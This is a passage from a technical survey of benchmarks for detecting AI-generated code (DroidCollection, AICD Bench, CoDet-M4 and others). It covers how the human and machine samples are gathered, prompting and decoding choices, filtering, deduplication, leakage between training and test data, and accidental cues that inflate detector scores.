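3. Measure how uncertain the detector is about each sample, for example by how much its answers vary between passes.
4. Remove the 7% of human samples with the highest uncertainty from the training data.
5. Train a new detector on the rest.

The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn patterns shared by many samples before memorising individual wrong labels. When a machine-written file is labelled as human, its style conflicts with its label, so the detector should classify it with low confidence.

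Three invented samples, all labelled human, show what this filter does and doesn't catch:

| Sample | Probability of being machine-written, in four passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | kept |
| B | 0.15, 0.70, 0.40, 0.85 | removed |
| C | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.99 | kept |

Sample C looks most like a mislabelled file, but the filter keeps it because the detector classifies it with high confidence. Sample B may well have been written by a person whose style resembles a model's.

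The ablation, which compares versions of the detector with and without individual training steps, shows small gains. The scores are weighted F1 out of 100:

| Labels | Detector size | Without the filter | With the filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Base | 99.15 | 99.18 | 0.03 |
| Two | Large | 99.22 | 99.25 | 0.03 |
| Three | Base | 93.86 | 94.36 | 0.50 |
| Three | Large | 94.43 | 95.17 | 0.74 |
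| Four | Base | 92.52 | 92.95 | 0.43 |
| Four | Large | 93.14 | 94.30 | 1.16 |

The filter is meant to remove machine-written code from the human class. It makes almost no difference when the detector only has to separate human code from machine-written code, where scores were already above 99 and had little room to improve. The gains are larger when the detector also has to recognise machine-refined and adversarial code, which resemble human code more closely. Removing ambiguous human samples would make these classes easier to separate even if every removed sample was correctly labelled.

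The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right. It has no comparison run that drops a random 7% of human samples, and each setting has only one score, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. Orel and colleagues also write that they measured uncertainty on the human part of the test set but removed samples from the training set. If they also removed test samples, part of the gain would come from an easier test.

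This filter is most likely to harm people whose code is already hard for a detector to classify. For example, DroidDetect misclassified a human-written Python function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function contains the comment "# Your code here", which looks like a placeholder from an exercise. Orel and colleagues think the error occurred because the comment resembles the way chatbots introduce their answers. If a filter removes such functions from the training data, the next detector will be trained on fewer examples of people writing them. Its false-positive rate on similar code could then rise even as its average score improves.

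Builders could check whether the filter is mostly discarding difficult human code by applying it to samples from before 2021 and samples from recent years. If it removed about 7% of each, it would mostly be discarding difficult human code, because the older group contains hardly any machine-written code. If it removed far more of the recent samples, that would be some evidence that it was finding code written by AI assistants, although changes in human style could have the same effect. DroidCollection's public release marks the suspicious samples, so other researchers can choose whether to leave them out.

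Other teams rely on dates instead, as Xu and colleagues did with their files from before 2022.

### Human code from outside The Stack

AICD Bench starts from DroidCollection and adds 50,000 human-written samples from The Heap. Orel and colleagues chose The Heap because it doesn't overlap with The Stack, the source of much of DroidCollection's human code. A detector therefore can't do well on those samples by remembering files from its training data. Code models are also less likely to have memorised the added samples.

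The Heap dates from 2025, however, and a file that appears in no major training collection can still have been written by a model. When the DroidCollection team ran DroidDetect on 15,000 Heap samples per programming language, the smaller version labelled 94.14% of them human-written and the larger version 96.28%. The remaining 5.9% and 3.7% could be false positives or correct detections, and there is no way to tell without dates for the files.

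A detector could separate the added human-written samples from the added hybrid ones by recognising the language. The 50,000 human-written samples cover eight languages but not Python, while the 100,000 hybrid samples come from Swallow Code, a Python collection.

### Whose code is missing

Beginners are poorly represented, partly because benchmark builders prefer code that works. CoDet-M4 includes only contest solutions that passed every test, which excludes the failed attempts that make up much of a novice's output. Recent beginners' code is also harder to confirm as human-written, because they appear to use models more than experienced programmers do. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that US programmers who had just joined GitHub used models for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

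Programmers who write their comments in other languages are also underrepresented. DroidCollection and AICD Bench keep a sample only if a program classifies its docstrings as English with more than 99% confidence. Many programs have no docstrings, so this filter doesn't exclude all such programmers. The DroidCollection team's printed examples include a C# program that asks its user, in Portuguese, how many characters a palindrome has. But the filter would exclude a Brazilian student who documents every function in Portuguese, and a detector would have few examples of code by people like her. GitHub also covers some countries only partially. Many Chinese developers use another platform, Gitee, which Daniotti and colleagues mention as a possible distortion in their estimate for China.

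The benchmarks contain no private company code. Patterson and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, object that the exercise-style problems in many benchmarks look little like the code in a typical software project. Their own files come from real projects, but only open-source ones from 2019 or earlier. A company could build a benchmark from its own repositories, where it may have better records of who wrote what, but it would still have to decide how old the code must be to count as human-written. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that models now write at least 75% of the companies' new code, so at companies like these, most of the code that is certainly human-written is several years old.

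## Producing the machine-written samples

Once benchmark builders have their human code, they ask language models to write counterparts to it. The prompt strongly affects how the two sides differ, and a detector may learn any difference it can find. Suppose the human sample is this invented Python function:

```python
def vowels(s):
    # y doesnt count
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        if c.lower() in "aeiou":
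            n += 1
    return n
```

The author chose one-letter names, wrote a loop where Python allows a single line, and left out an apostrophe.

Builders have used at least five kinds of prompt. Some appear in CoDet-M4 and DroidCollection, and others in two further collections from 2025. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMirage*, had ten models write counterparts to 10,000 human files in ten languages. Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025), in *MultiAIGCD*, gave six models 800 programming problems from CodeNet. For the vowel counter, the generator would see something like this:

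| Method | What the generator sees | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | "Read a string and print how many vowels it has. Do not count y." | CoDet-M4, DroidCollection, MultiAIGCD |
| Docstring and first line | "def vowels(s):" and "Count the vowels in s." | CoDet-M4, DroidCollection |
| Inverse instruction | "Write a Python function that loops over a string, counts vowels in either case, leaves out y and returns the total." | DroidCollection, AICD Bench |
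| Specification by a reader model | "Purpose: count vowels. Input: a string. Output: an integer. Ignore case. Exclude y." | CodeMirage, Xu and colleagues |
| Invented programmer | "Build a tool that rates the readability of customer emails." | DroidCollection |

### What each prompt leaves in the code

A problem statement contains none of the human's code, so the model has to choose its own approach and names. This method works only where statements exist, mostly on contest and practice sites. Models also tend to borrow names from the statement. On AICD Bench, Orel and colleagues examined a simple classifier that weighs words and short phrases, and found that it associated names such as "answer", "output" and "result" with models, and "li", "nums" and "cur" with people. Time pressure on human contestants may explain part of this difference.

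Specific requests in the prompt also affect the generated code. For LeetCode problems in CoDet-M4, Orel and colleagues used some prompts that asked for test cases and others that asked for every variable name to be shortened to a single letter. Single-letter names would make the model's vowel counter look much more like the human one.

A docstring describes what the function should do but not the project around it, so the model can't call the project's own helper functions unless it guesses their names. For DroidCollection, Orel and colleagues gave base models, which only continue a text, both the docstring and the function's first line. The model would then write only the body and keep the person's names, such as "vowels" and "s". Models trained to follow instructions got the docstring and a request to implement it. Neither method works for code without a description, such as the vowel counter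 above.

DroidCollection fills that gap with inverse instructions, which are prompts derived from existing human code. GPT-4o-mini or one of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was shown the code and asked for a summary and an instruction that would lead another model to write code with similar functionality and structure. A generator then wrote code from the instruction.

The request for similar structure preserves much of the human's design. One of the team's examples starts from a Go function that creates labels for a cluster's performance metrics. The instruction lists the function's steps in order: check for a site name, create two labels if it exists and one if it doesn't, then log the result. A generator that follows it will reproduce the design, but not the misspelled variable name in the human's log message. This helps if the detector is meant to learn style, but it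 gives the detector few examples of the designs a model would produce on its own.

The instructions also leave out other details of the human code. The C# program that asks its user in Portuguese about palindromes has an English instruction that doesn't mention Portuguese, so the machine-written counterpart will probably address its user in English. Another instruction is for a JavaScript function called "Teth", but the human code paired with it defines "Tbtc".

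Xu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same idea in October 2026:

1. A reader model, GPT-5.6, summarises a whole human file as a specification.
2. The program picks one of four writer models at random.
3. The writer implements the specification without seeing the human file.

The random choice gives each writer about a quarter of the files, which makes one model's usual length or density of comments less useful as a clue. GPT-5.6 is also one of the writers, so it does both jobs for about a quarter of the files, in separate calls.

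Guo and colleagues had already withheld the human-written file from the generator in CodeMirage. Their summaries list the names of the file's libraries, functions, classes and variables, and their prompts give its length. Names and length are therefore less useful to a detector, but the machine-written files are also less typical of what a model would write by itself. In the vowel counter, for example, the model would probably reuse the names "n" and "c".

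A specification describes what a file does, so parts that don't affect its behaviour tend to get lost. Xu and colleagues say their method removes licence headers and dead code (code that never runs) from the machine-written samples. This is partly why they regard their scores as an upper bound.

Orel and colleagues were concerned that prompts based on human code produce unrepresentative machine-written code, so they generated part of DroidCollection from invented programmer profiles instead. Each profile combines nine traits, including main language, field of work, commenting style and proneness to error. The eight traits with published options alone allow 87,480 combinations. GPT-4o wrote a "non-trivial" task that a programmer with a given profile might do at work, and other models then wrote the code.

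These samples have no human counterpart, so a detector can learn their subject matter instead of their style. They also reflect what GPT-4o generates as typical programming work. AICD Bench, which builds on DroidCollection, contains a machine-written Java class called "IoTSecurityFramework" that may well have come from a task like this, though Orel and colleagues don't give its origin. The vowel counter is too trivial to have been produced this way.

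### Writers that see the original

A builder could skip the description and simply ask a model to rewrite the human function. The CoDet-M4 team did this for some of its mixed samples, with a prompt for code that does the same but is "written differently". For the vowel counter, the result might be:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    # The letter "y" is not counted as a vowel.
    count = 0
    for char in text:
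        if char.lower() in "aeiou":
            count += 1
    return count
```

The rewritten code still has the person's loop, order of steps and idea for the comment. A detector trained on many such pairs can do well by learning what models change when they rewrite, such as replacing short names and tidying comments. A model that starts from a specification might instead write the whole body as one line with Python's "sum" function. That version has no human structure and no edits, so a detector that had learned to recognise edits might miss it. Xu and colleagues therefore separate reading the human code from writing the new code.

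Their experiments test only one direction of this argument. They trained detectors on files written from specifications and tested them on full rewrites, where the model had seen the original. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.972 on the rewrites and 0.964 on new files written from specifications. UniXcoder and DroidDetect also scored almost the same on both. Training on specifications therefore seems to prepare a detector for full rewrites. Xu and colleagues don't report the reverse test, training on rewrites and testing on code written from specifications, so their reason for hiding the original is plausible but unproven. When asked for a whole new implementation, current models may write much the same file whether or not they have seen the original.

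MultiAIGCD had models solve problems from scratch, repair human programs that crashed, and repair human programs that printed the wrong output. Repairs make up about two thirds of its 121,271 machine-written samples. Demirok and colleagues label every repair AI-generated, even though it may change only a line or two. Students ask for this kind of help, so the scenarios are realistic, but training a detector on the whole collection means training it on a lot of human code labeled AI-generated. The detectors the team tested were less accurate on repairs.

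### Choosing the generators

The collections differ greatly in how many generators they use and how recent those models are.

| Collection | Generators | Models | Newest model dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDet-M4 (late 2024) | 5 | GPT-4o, CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, CodeQwen 1.5 7B, Nxcode 7B | mid-2024 |
| CodeMirage (May 2025) | 10 | Includes o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 | early 2025 |
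| MultiAIGCD (2025) | 6 | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | early 2025 |
| DroidCollection (2025) | 43 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and 41 open models | January 2025 |
| AICD Bench (September 2025) | 77 | DroidCollection's models and others, such as Qwen3, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues (October 2026), training | 4 | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 | 2026 |
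| Xu and colleagues, held out for testing | 4 | Qwen3-Coder-Plus, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 |

Cost explains much of the difference. Researchers can run small open models on their own hardware, while commercial providers charge for every token. Of DroidCollection's 43 generators, 28 have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Orel and colleagues say they left out newer reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, mainly because of the price of commercial access. These models generate long reasoning before they answer, and users pay for those tokens too. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, half a million samples of 500 tokens each would cost $2,500. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning per sample would raise the bill to $27,500. The CoDet-M4 team also preferred small models because people can easily run them locally.

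The number of generators overstates the variety because some are versions of the same model. DroidCollection counts the base and instruction-following versions of a model separately, and it lists Llama 3.3 70B twice, once in a "Turbo" version. One of CoDet-M4's five generators, Nxcode, is a further-trained version of another, CodeQwen 1.5. Large collections also have fewer samples from each model. DroidCollection averages 8,458 per generator, compared with 50,866 in CoDet-M4.

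By December 2026, the newest model in AICD Bench was about a year and a half old, and the newest in DroidCollection was nearly two years old. Neither collection includes Anthropic's Claude models, although Claude Code was already common on GitHub in 2025. A detector trained on these collections learns to recognize machine-written code mostly from the output of small models that few students or professional programmers would choose today.

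A generator's age matters because code from newer models can be harder to tell from human code. The classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained on function metrics, for example, did far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu and colleagues come much closer to current practice but use only eight generators and few prompts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. The likelihood ratio did as well on the held-out models as on the four it was trained on, which is somewhat reassuring.

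### Decoding settings

A decoding rule picks each token from the probabilities that the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and the temperature T controls how much the draw favours probable tokens. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The lower the temperature, the more often sampling picks the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

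Suppose a model is about to name the variable in the vowel counter, and at temperature 1 it gives "count" a probability of 0.5, "n" 0.3 and "total" 0.2. The last column shows the average log-probability of the chosen name, measured with the probabilities at temperature 1:

| Setting | "count" | "n" | "total" | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Temperature 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.86 |
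| Top-p 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −1.10 |

Likelihood detectors depend on that last column. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual log-probability with the expected value under its reference model. If the reference model had exactly these probabilities, the expected value would be −1.03. Greedy output would be above that and look machine-written. Output sampled at temperature 1 would match it on average, and output at temperature 2 would be below it. The same generator can therefore look easy or hard to detect depending on the temperature setting, which is unrelated to its ability.

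Beam search also favours probable output. It keeps several partial answers at each step, extends them all, and finally returns the one with the highest total probability.

Orel and colleagues varied the decoding settings in DroidCollection because earlier research had found that text produced by greedy decoding was easier to detect. They used greedy decoding, six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, several top-k and top-p limits, and beam search with two to eight partial answers. They also discarded code that a parser couldn't read. This probably removed many of the samples generated at temperature 2.0, so the remaining samples may come disproportionately from less random settings. CoDet-M4 used temperatures drawn at random between 0.4 and 1. For CodeMirage, Guo and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, which are closest to what someone using a chat assistant gets.

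Xu and colleagues generated their samples at a temperature of 0.7. That should help likelihood detectors slightly, yet log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on whole files. Xu and colleagues link the failure to generators that were not given the original code. But the two statistics also failed on full rewrites, where the generators were given it, with AUROCs of 0.441 and 0.365. The reference model may be the problem instead, because a low temperature helps only if the reference model and the generator assign high probability to the same tokens.

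### Whether the code works

None of the teams describes testing whether the generated programs work. For CoDet-M4, the human contest solutions had to pass every test on their site, but the team only removed irrelevant responses from the models' output and extracted the code. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fail many contest problems, so the dataset probably compares correct human programs with a mix of correct and incorrect machine-written ones. A detector could notice missing special cases or overly simple solutions without running the code. Orel and colleagues found the machine-written code slightly less complex, measured by syntax tree depth.

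Demirok and colleagues used parsers to check the syntax of the Java and Python code in MultiAIGCD, and looked for typical keywords in the Go code. Their human-written samples include programs that crashed or gave wrong answers, so correctness distinguishes human from machine-written code less clearly than it does in CoDet-M4.

The CodeMirage team checks each generated file for length and copying. A program compares it with the human-written file using BLEU, a measure of how many short token sequences two texts share. If the score is 0.5 or higher, or the lengths differ too much, the model generates the file again, and after several failures the team discards the sample. This keeps memorised files out of the machine-written samples. It also removes cases where a person and a model independently write nearly the same code, which are the hardest for a detector.

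### Code that agents sign

All the machine-written samples in these collections come from researchers' own prompts. A coding agent, by contrast, reads a project's files, changes several of them, runs the tests and revises its work, often over many steps. Xu and colleagues point out that a model working inside human code inherits its naming and layout, so an agent's vowel counter might have one-letter names because the rest of the file does. Agents now draft a large share of GitHub's pull requests, so this difference affects much real code.

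Some coding agents mark their commits, for example with a standard phrase in the commit message. A benchmark builder could collect the lines added in these commits and label them machine-written. The builder could keep the collection current without paying to generate code, and real users would have written the prompts. In projects that run tests before accepting a change, much of the code would also have passed those tests.

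A signature is good evidence that a tool took part in a commit, although anyone can type the same phrase. It is weaker evidence that the tool wrote any particular line. The person may have edited the agent's draft before committing it, or the agent may have moved an old human-written function to another file, where it appears as newly added. Many projects also combine a pull request's commits when they accept it, which puts the agent's lines and a reviewer's corrections under one signature. A signature often identifies the tool but not the model behind it, so it may not help benchmark builders compare generators.

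Signed code is also a skewed sample of machine-written code. Khosravani and Mockus found that Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf leave few or no traces in commits, so a collection built from signatures would contain plenty of Claude Code's work and almost nothing from the other three.

For the same reason, unsigned commits from the same months can't serve as the human samples. Versions of the same files from before 2021 would match the project and its subject matter, but they have the same problems as other old code.

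## Filtering and splitting the data, and the accidental cues that remain

Benchmark builders clean their human-written and machine-written samples, then divide them into training and test data. Cleaning excludes some kinds of code from the benchmark, so detectors are neither trained nor tested on them. How the builders split the data determines how much a detector can gain by memorizing its training samples. Accidental cues may remain after both steps. These are features that separate human from machine code because of how the builders collected it rather than who wrote it.

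### The filters in order

Orel and colleagues applied the filters below to DroidCollection's samples and later used the same limits for AICD Bench. The right-hand column illustrates the kind of real code each filter would discard.

| Step | What the filter keeps | What it would discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code that a parser can turn into a syntax tree | A beginner's program with a missing bracket |
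| 2 | Syntax trees 2 to 31 levels deep | A very deeply nested expression |
| 3 | Samples whose longest line has 12 to 400 characters | JavaScript compressed onto one line |
| 4 | Samples whose lines average 5 to 140 characters | A file of long embedded data strings |
| 5 | Samples of 6 to 300 lines | A two-line getter, or a 500-line module |
| 6 | Samples in which 20% to 75% of characters are letters or digits | Configuration files, or files that are mostly prose |
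| 7 | Docstrings classified as English with more than 99% confidence | A function documented in Portuguese |
| 8 | One sample from each group of near-duplicates | Copies of a popular library file |

The human-written vowel counter from the previous section passes. It has seven lines, with an average of 17 characters and a maximum of 32, and 46% of its characters are letters or digits. The shorter version that a model might write with Python's "sum" function doesn't pass:

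```python
def count_vowels(text):
    return sum(c.lower() in "aeiou" for c in text)
```

This version has only two lines, so step 5 removes it. A detector would then train on the person's loop but not the model's shortcut.

Short code is also hard to classify, so removing it probably raises the scores. Orel and colleagues examined AICD Bench samples that every detector got wrong. One was a human-written contest answer that reads a contest name and a number and prints "yes" or "no". It has six lines of code, the minimum the benchmark allows, and they suggest this gives a detector too little evidence. Even shorter functions are common in real projects. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that their limits exclude very short, verbose, complex or badly structured code, and they plan to relax these limits.

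Some of the filters are there partly to make the task harder. They remove code with broken syntax, which could reveal a weak model, and files of extreme length, which could reveal either class. But the two classes can still differ in length within the same limits. If human-written files averaged 200 lines and machine-written ones 40, most of both would pass, and a detector could still do well by counting lines.

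### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

AICD Bench has about two million samples, which make two trillion possible pairs, far too many to compare in full. The last filter therefore uses MinHash, a method that reduces each sample to a short list of numbers. It first breaks the code into small overlapping pieces, such as pairs of neighbouring tokens. The similarity of two samples is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of pieces that at least one of them contains.

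Take the lines "return a + b" and "return a + c". Each has three pairs of tokens. They share two pairs, and there are four different pairs in total, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. MinHash estimates this number without comparing the pairs directly. A hash function turns each pair into an arbitrary but repeatable number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each line. It then does the same with other hash functions. In this example there are four, with invented values:

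| Pair of tokens | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a | both lines | 12 | 47 | 83 | 35 |
| a + | both lines | 58 | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| + b | first line | 33 | 25 | 20 | 52 |
| + c | second line | 71 | 64 | 45 | 18 |
| *Smallest, first line* | | 12 | 9 | 20 | 35 |
| *Smallest, second line* | | 12 | 9 | 45 | 18 |

The smallest numbers agree for two of the four hash functions, so the estimate is 0.5. This works because each of the four pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number under a hash function, and the two lines' smallest numbers agree exactly when they share that pair. A real program might use 128 hash functions, which would typically put the estimate within about 0.035 of a true similarity of 0.8. It can then group samples whose lists of smallest numbers partly agree and compare only the samples within each group.

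For AICD Bench, Orel and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.8 and applied it to the old and new samples together. Two samples with 100 different pieces each must share at least 89 to count as near-duplicates. Renaming variables is enough to keep a pair far below that threshold. The human-written vowel counter and the model's rewrite, which uses the same loop with new names, have a similarity of 0.30 when comments are removed and pairs of tokens are compared. Deduplication therefore removes copies but not programs that solve the same problem in the same way.

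The threshold can also remove mixed files that a model barely changed. When a model completes a file in DroidCollection, it keeps between 10% and 85% of the human-written lines. Suppose it keeps 85 of 100 lines and writes 15 new ones. Measured on whole lines, the similarity to the original is 85/115, or 0.74, so the filter keeps both files. If five of the model's new lines match the person's, the similarity rises to 90/110, or 0.82, and the filter removes one of the two files. The filter is therefore most likely to remove a file from the pairs whose human and mixed versions are hardest to tell apart.

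### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that the test data shares something with the training data that it wouldn't share with new code. Datasets are usually split at random, sample by sample, often with the same class proportions on each side. This allows several kinds of leakage even after deduplication.

| What the two sides share | What a detector could remember | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
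| A repository | Project names, house style, a copyright notice | Split by repository |
| A contest problem | Names and numbers from the problem statement | Split by problem |
| A human-machine pair | The program's content, with the opposite label | Keep pairs together |

Contest problems are a serious risk in CoDet-M4 because it has dozens of human solutions to each Codeforces problem, so a random split would leave almost every problem in the test data also in the training data. If most of a problem's training solutions are human-written, a detector could learn to associate that problem with human authors and label its test solutions as human too.

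Splitting a pair between the training and test sets can lower the score instead. If the human half is in the training set, a detector that has memorized its content will tend to label the machine-written half human too. The lower score is still misleading, because the error comes from memorization and wouldn't occur on new code.

Xu and colleagues split their data by a hash of the repository. For example, a builder could turn each repository's name into a number from 0 to 99 and send 0 to 79 to training, 80 to 89 to development and 90 to 99 to testing. All the files from one repository then go into the same set, along with the machine-written counterparts made from them. Files added later join the rest of their repository without any record of earlier choices. But a copy of a project under another name can get a different number, so this split still needs deduplication.

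Splitting by repository doesn't remove patterns that hold across repositories. In a random split, a detector could learn that one company's copyright notice marks human code. In a repository split, it can't learn anything about a company that appears only in the test data, but it can still learn that copyright notices mark human code. The machine-written files that Xu and colleagues made from specifications lack licence headers, so this rule would work on both their training and test data.

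Some evidence suggests that duplicates matter less than expected, though it comes from prose rather than code. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) audited ten collections of scientific writing, including one that stored each human abstract about five times. When near-duplicates were kept together instead of being split at random, two detectors' average macro F1 scores fell by only 0.005 and 0.006. However, several of the collections had almost no duplicates. On others, an accidental cue already gave one detector a nearly perfect score, so remembering duplicates could hardly have raised it.

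### Cues that survive cleaning

Leftover chat formatting is the clearest accidental cue in the code benchmarks. Chatbots usually put code in a Markdown block whose first line names the language. If a program strips only the block's markers, the name stays on its own line. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found such lines in about 5,000 of the contest's 500,000 training samples. They first submitted an answer that labelled every test sample human. Adding a rule that flagged samples with a stray language name raised macro F1 by 0.05.

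The parser filter can't be relied on to catch these lines. Most of the contest's training samples are in Python, and a line containing only "python" is valid Python syntax because it could be a variable name, although the program would crash when it ran. The rule would be nearly useless to a teacher, because a student who pasted in the stray line would see the crash and delete it.

Yotkova and colleagues also found ordinary sentences mixed in with the code. They trained a small classifier on Stack Overflow code and Twitch messages to tell lines of code from lines of text. When they flagged samples in which more than 30% of the lines looked like text, they got almost no false positives on the training data. Some machine-written samples also end abruptly, perhaps because the generator reached its length limit, whereas a person using a model at work would probably ask it to continue.

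Contest templates are a subtler accidental cue. Orel and colleagues applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token pushed a prediction towards one class, to detectors trained on AICD Bench's contest-style code. The detectors gave too much weight to standard openings such as "#include" and "class Solution", the wrapper that the practice site LeetCode requires. Outside contest code, words like "summary" and the marks that begin a comment often led the detectors to flag code wrongly.

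Every detector flagged one human-written program, a LeetCode answer inside "class Solution", as machine-written. Orel and colleagues attribute the error to the program's boilerplate and docstring, but the class wrapper may have caused it. CoDet-M4, which supplied some of the contest code, has far more machine-written than human-written LeetCode samples. If that imbalance carried over, a detector could learn to associate "class Solution" with machine-written code.

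Orel and colleagues found that each machine-written sample in this task was caught by at least one detector. They infer that detectors recognise machine-written code well but struggle with the variety of human code. But a detector that flagged almost all unfamiliar code as machine-written would produce the same pattern.

SHAP analysis also showed that, in the four-class task, a human-written licence header pushed predictions away from "hybrid". This makes sense if models tend to drop headers when they rewrite files, but the cue would fail if a user told a coding agent to leave the header unchanged.

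File length seems to be a weak cue, at least in the data Xu and colleagues collected. The machine-written files average 93 lines and the human-written ones 81. A classifier given only the line and character counts had an AUROC of 0.553 on these files.

Some benchmarks also don't match human-written files with machine-written versions, which makes it easier for a detector to learn where a file came from. Xu and colleagues tried to adapt ImBD, a detector that trains a language model to prefer the machine-written version of a file over the human one. AICD Bench and DroidCollection have no identifiers linking the two versions, so the team paired files by language, source and length. On AICD Bench's four-class data, the model preferred the machine-written file in 94.8% of held-out pairs, yet the finished detector had an AUROC of 0.399. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned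 to recognise the collection instead of the writing style.

### How an audit of prose benchmarks tested for cues

Voznyuk and Grabovoy have the most thorough test for accidental cues. They studied abstracts, paper introductions and peer reviews rather than code, but most of the test could be adapted to code.

The first test used a probe, a simple classifier whose only inputs are 27 surface features, such as text length and the rates of line breaks and punctuation marks, not the words themselves. The probe reached a macro F1 between 0.833 and 0.997 on the ten collections. On three collections of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, four formatting features were enough for an AUROC of at least 0.943.

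The cause was formatting. The human abstracts had kept their original line breaks, with a median line length of 76 characters, while most of the models' answers were a single long line. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space but only about 2% of the machine-written ones did, so checking for a double space distinguished them with about 99% accuracy.

A probe shows that a cue exists in the data, but a detector might not use it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine-written texts and left every letter and digit as it was:

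1. Measure the typical line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes of each class.
2. Give each machine-written text the human formatting and score it again.
3. Give the same text typical machine formatting and score it again, as a placebo.
4. Subtract the effect of the placebo from the effect of the human formatting.

The placebo is needed because any edit might change a detector's score. On the three arXiv collections, human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of a popular ChatGPT detector's correct decisions, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The detector had initially recognised fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts, and these percentages cover only those. Across all the machine-written abstracts, its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more with human formatting than with the placebo. The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely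 changed.

One collection served as a further check because it had the opposite cue, with line breaks only in the machine-written introductions. Applying the human formatting there reversed 7.9% of the ChatGPT detector's correct decisions, while applying the machine formatting reversed 41.8%. The detector evidently treated line breaks as a sign of a human author, regardless of who had used them.

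A RoBERTa model trained on the raw arXiv abstracts had a macro F1 of 0.333 on four collections without the formatting cue, the score for giving every text the same label. Removing the formatting differences before training raised the average on those four collections to 0.652. The score on the arXiv collections fell by 0.225, which suggests that much of the original success came from line breaks.

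Whether a model can use such a cue also depends on its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks, scored at least 0.995 on the raw arXiv abstracts, while DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, scored between 0.687 and 0.773. Comparing the two models on these benchmarks would mostly measure how they treat whitespace.

### Layout and comments in code

At first sight, layout seems to be an equally strong cue in code. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on simple measurements of layout, names, comments and structure from 500,000 DroidCollection samples, then tested them on another 100,000. The best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.994 for a classifier built on CodeBERT's vectors. The random forest's most important features were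 average leading spaces, average leading tabs and the share of blank lines.

The forest also used all the other features, so its score doesn't show that layout alone could reach 0.995. Nirob and colleagues didn't retrain it without the layout features or test it on reformatted code. They suggest that CodeBERT's vectors may generalize better to unfamiliar data, but their experiment doesn't test this because the test data came from the same benchmark.

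Xu and colleagues did test layout separately. Their whitespace probe is the classifier built on nine whitespace counts, whose average AUROC was only 0.600. They also erased formatting from the test files and scored them again with the likelihood ratio, the detector they had already trained. A soft version standardised line endings, removed spaces at the ends of lines and merged consecutive blank lines. A hard version also removed all indentation and blank lines and reduced every run of spaces to one. The AUROCs were:

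| Kind of machine-written file | Whitespace probe | Detector, original files | Soft erasure | Hard erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.925 |
| The same, by models not used in training | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.941 |
| Full rewrite | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| Completed | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.699 | 0.675 |
| Refactored | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.741 |
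| Gaps filled | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.802 |

The detector's AUROC fell by 3.5 points on average on the hard version. The detector clearly uses much more than layout, since even with no layout left it reached an AUROC of 0.925 on files written from a specification. But the experiment had no control for the effect of editing itself, so some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the edited files, such as Python without indentation, which isn't valid code.

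AUROC may also understate the loss. In a separate experiment, the team left some kinds of token out of the score:

| Tokens scored | AUROC | Machine-written files caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.837 | 47.1% |
| All except comments | 0.802 | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 0.787 | 22.9% |
| Code only | 0.744 | 6.4% |

Ignoring comments also lowered AUROC by 3.5 points and cut the share of files detected by more than half. Xu and colleagues report only AUROCs for the formatting experiment. Erasing layout could have reduced the share detected by a similar amount at a strict threshold, and the 3.5-point drop in AUROC would not show it.

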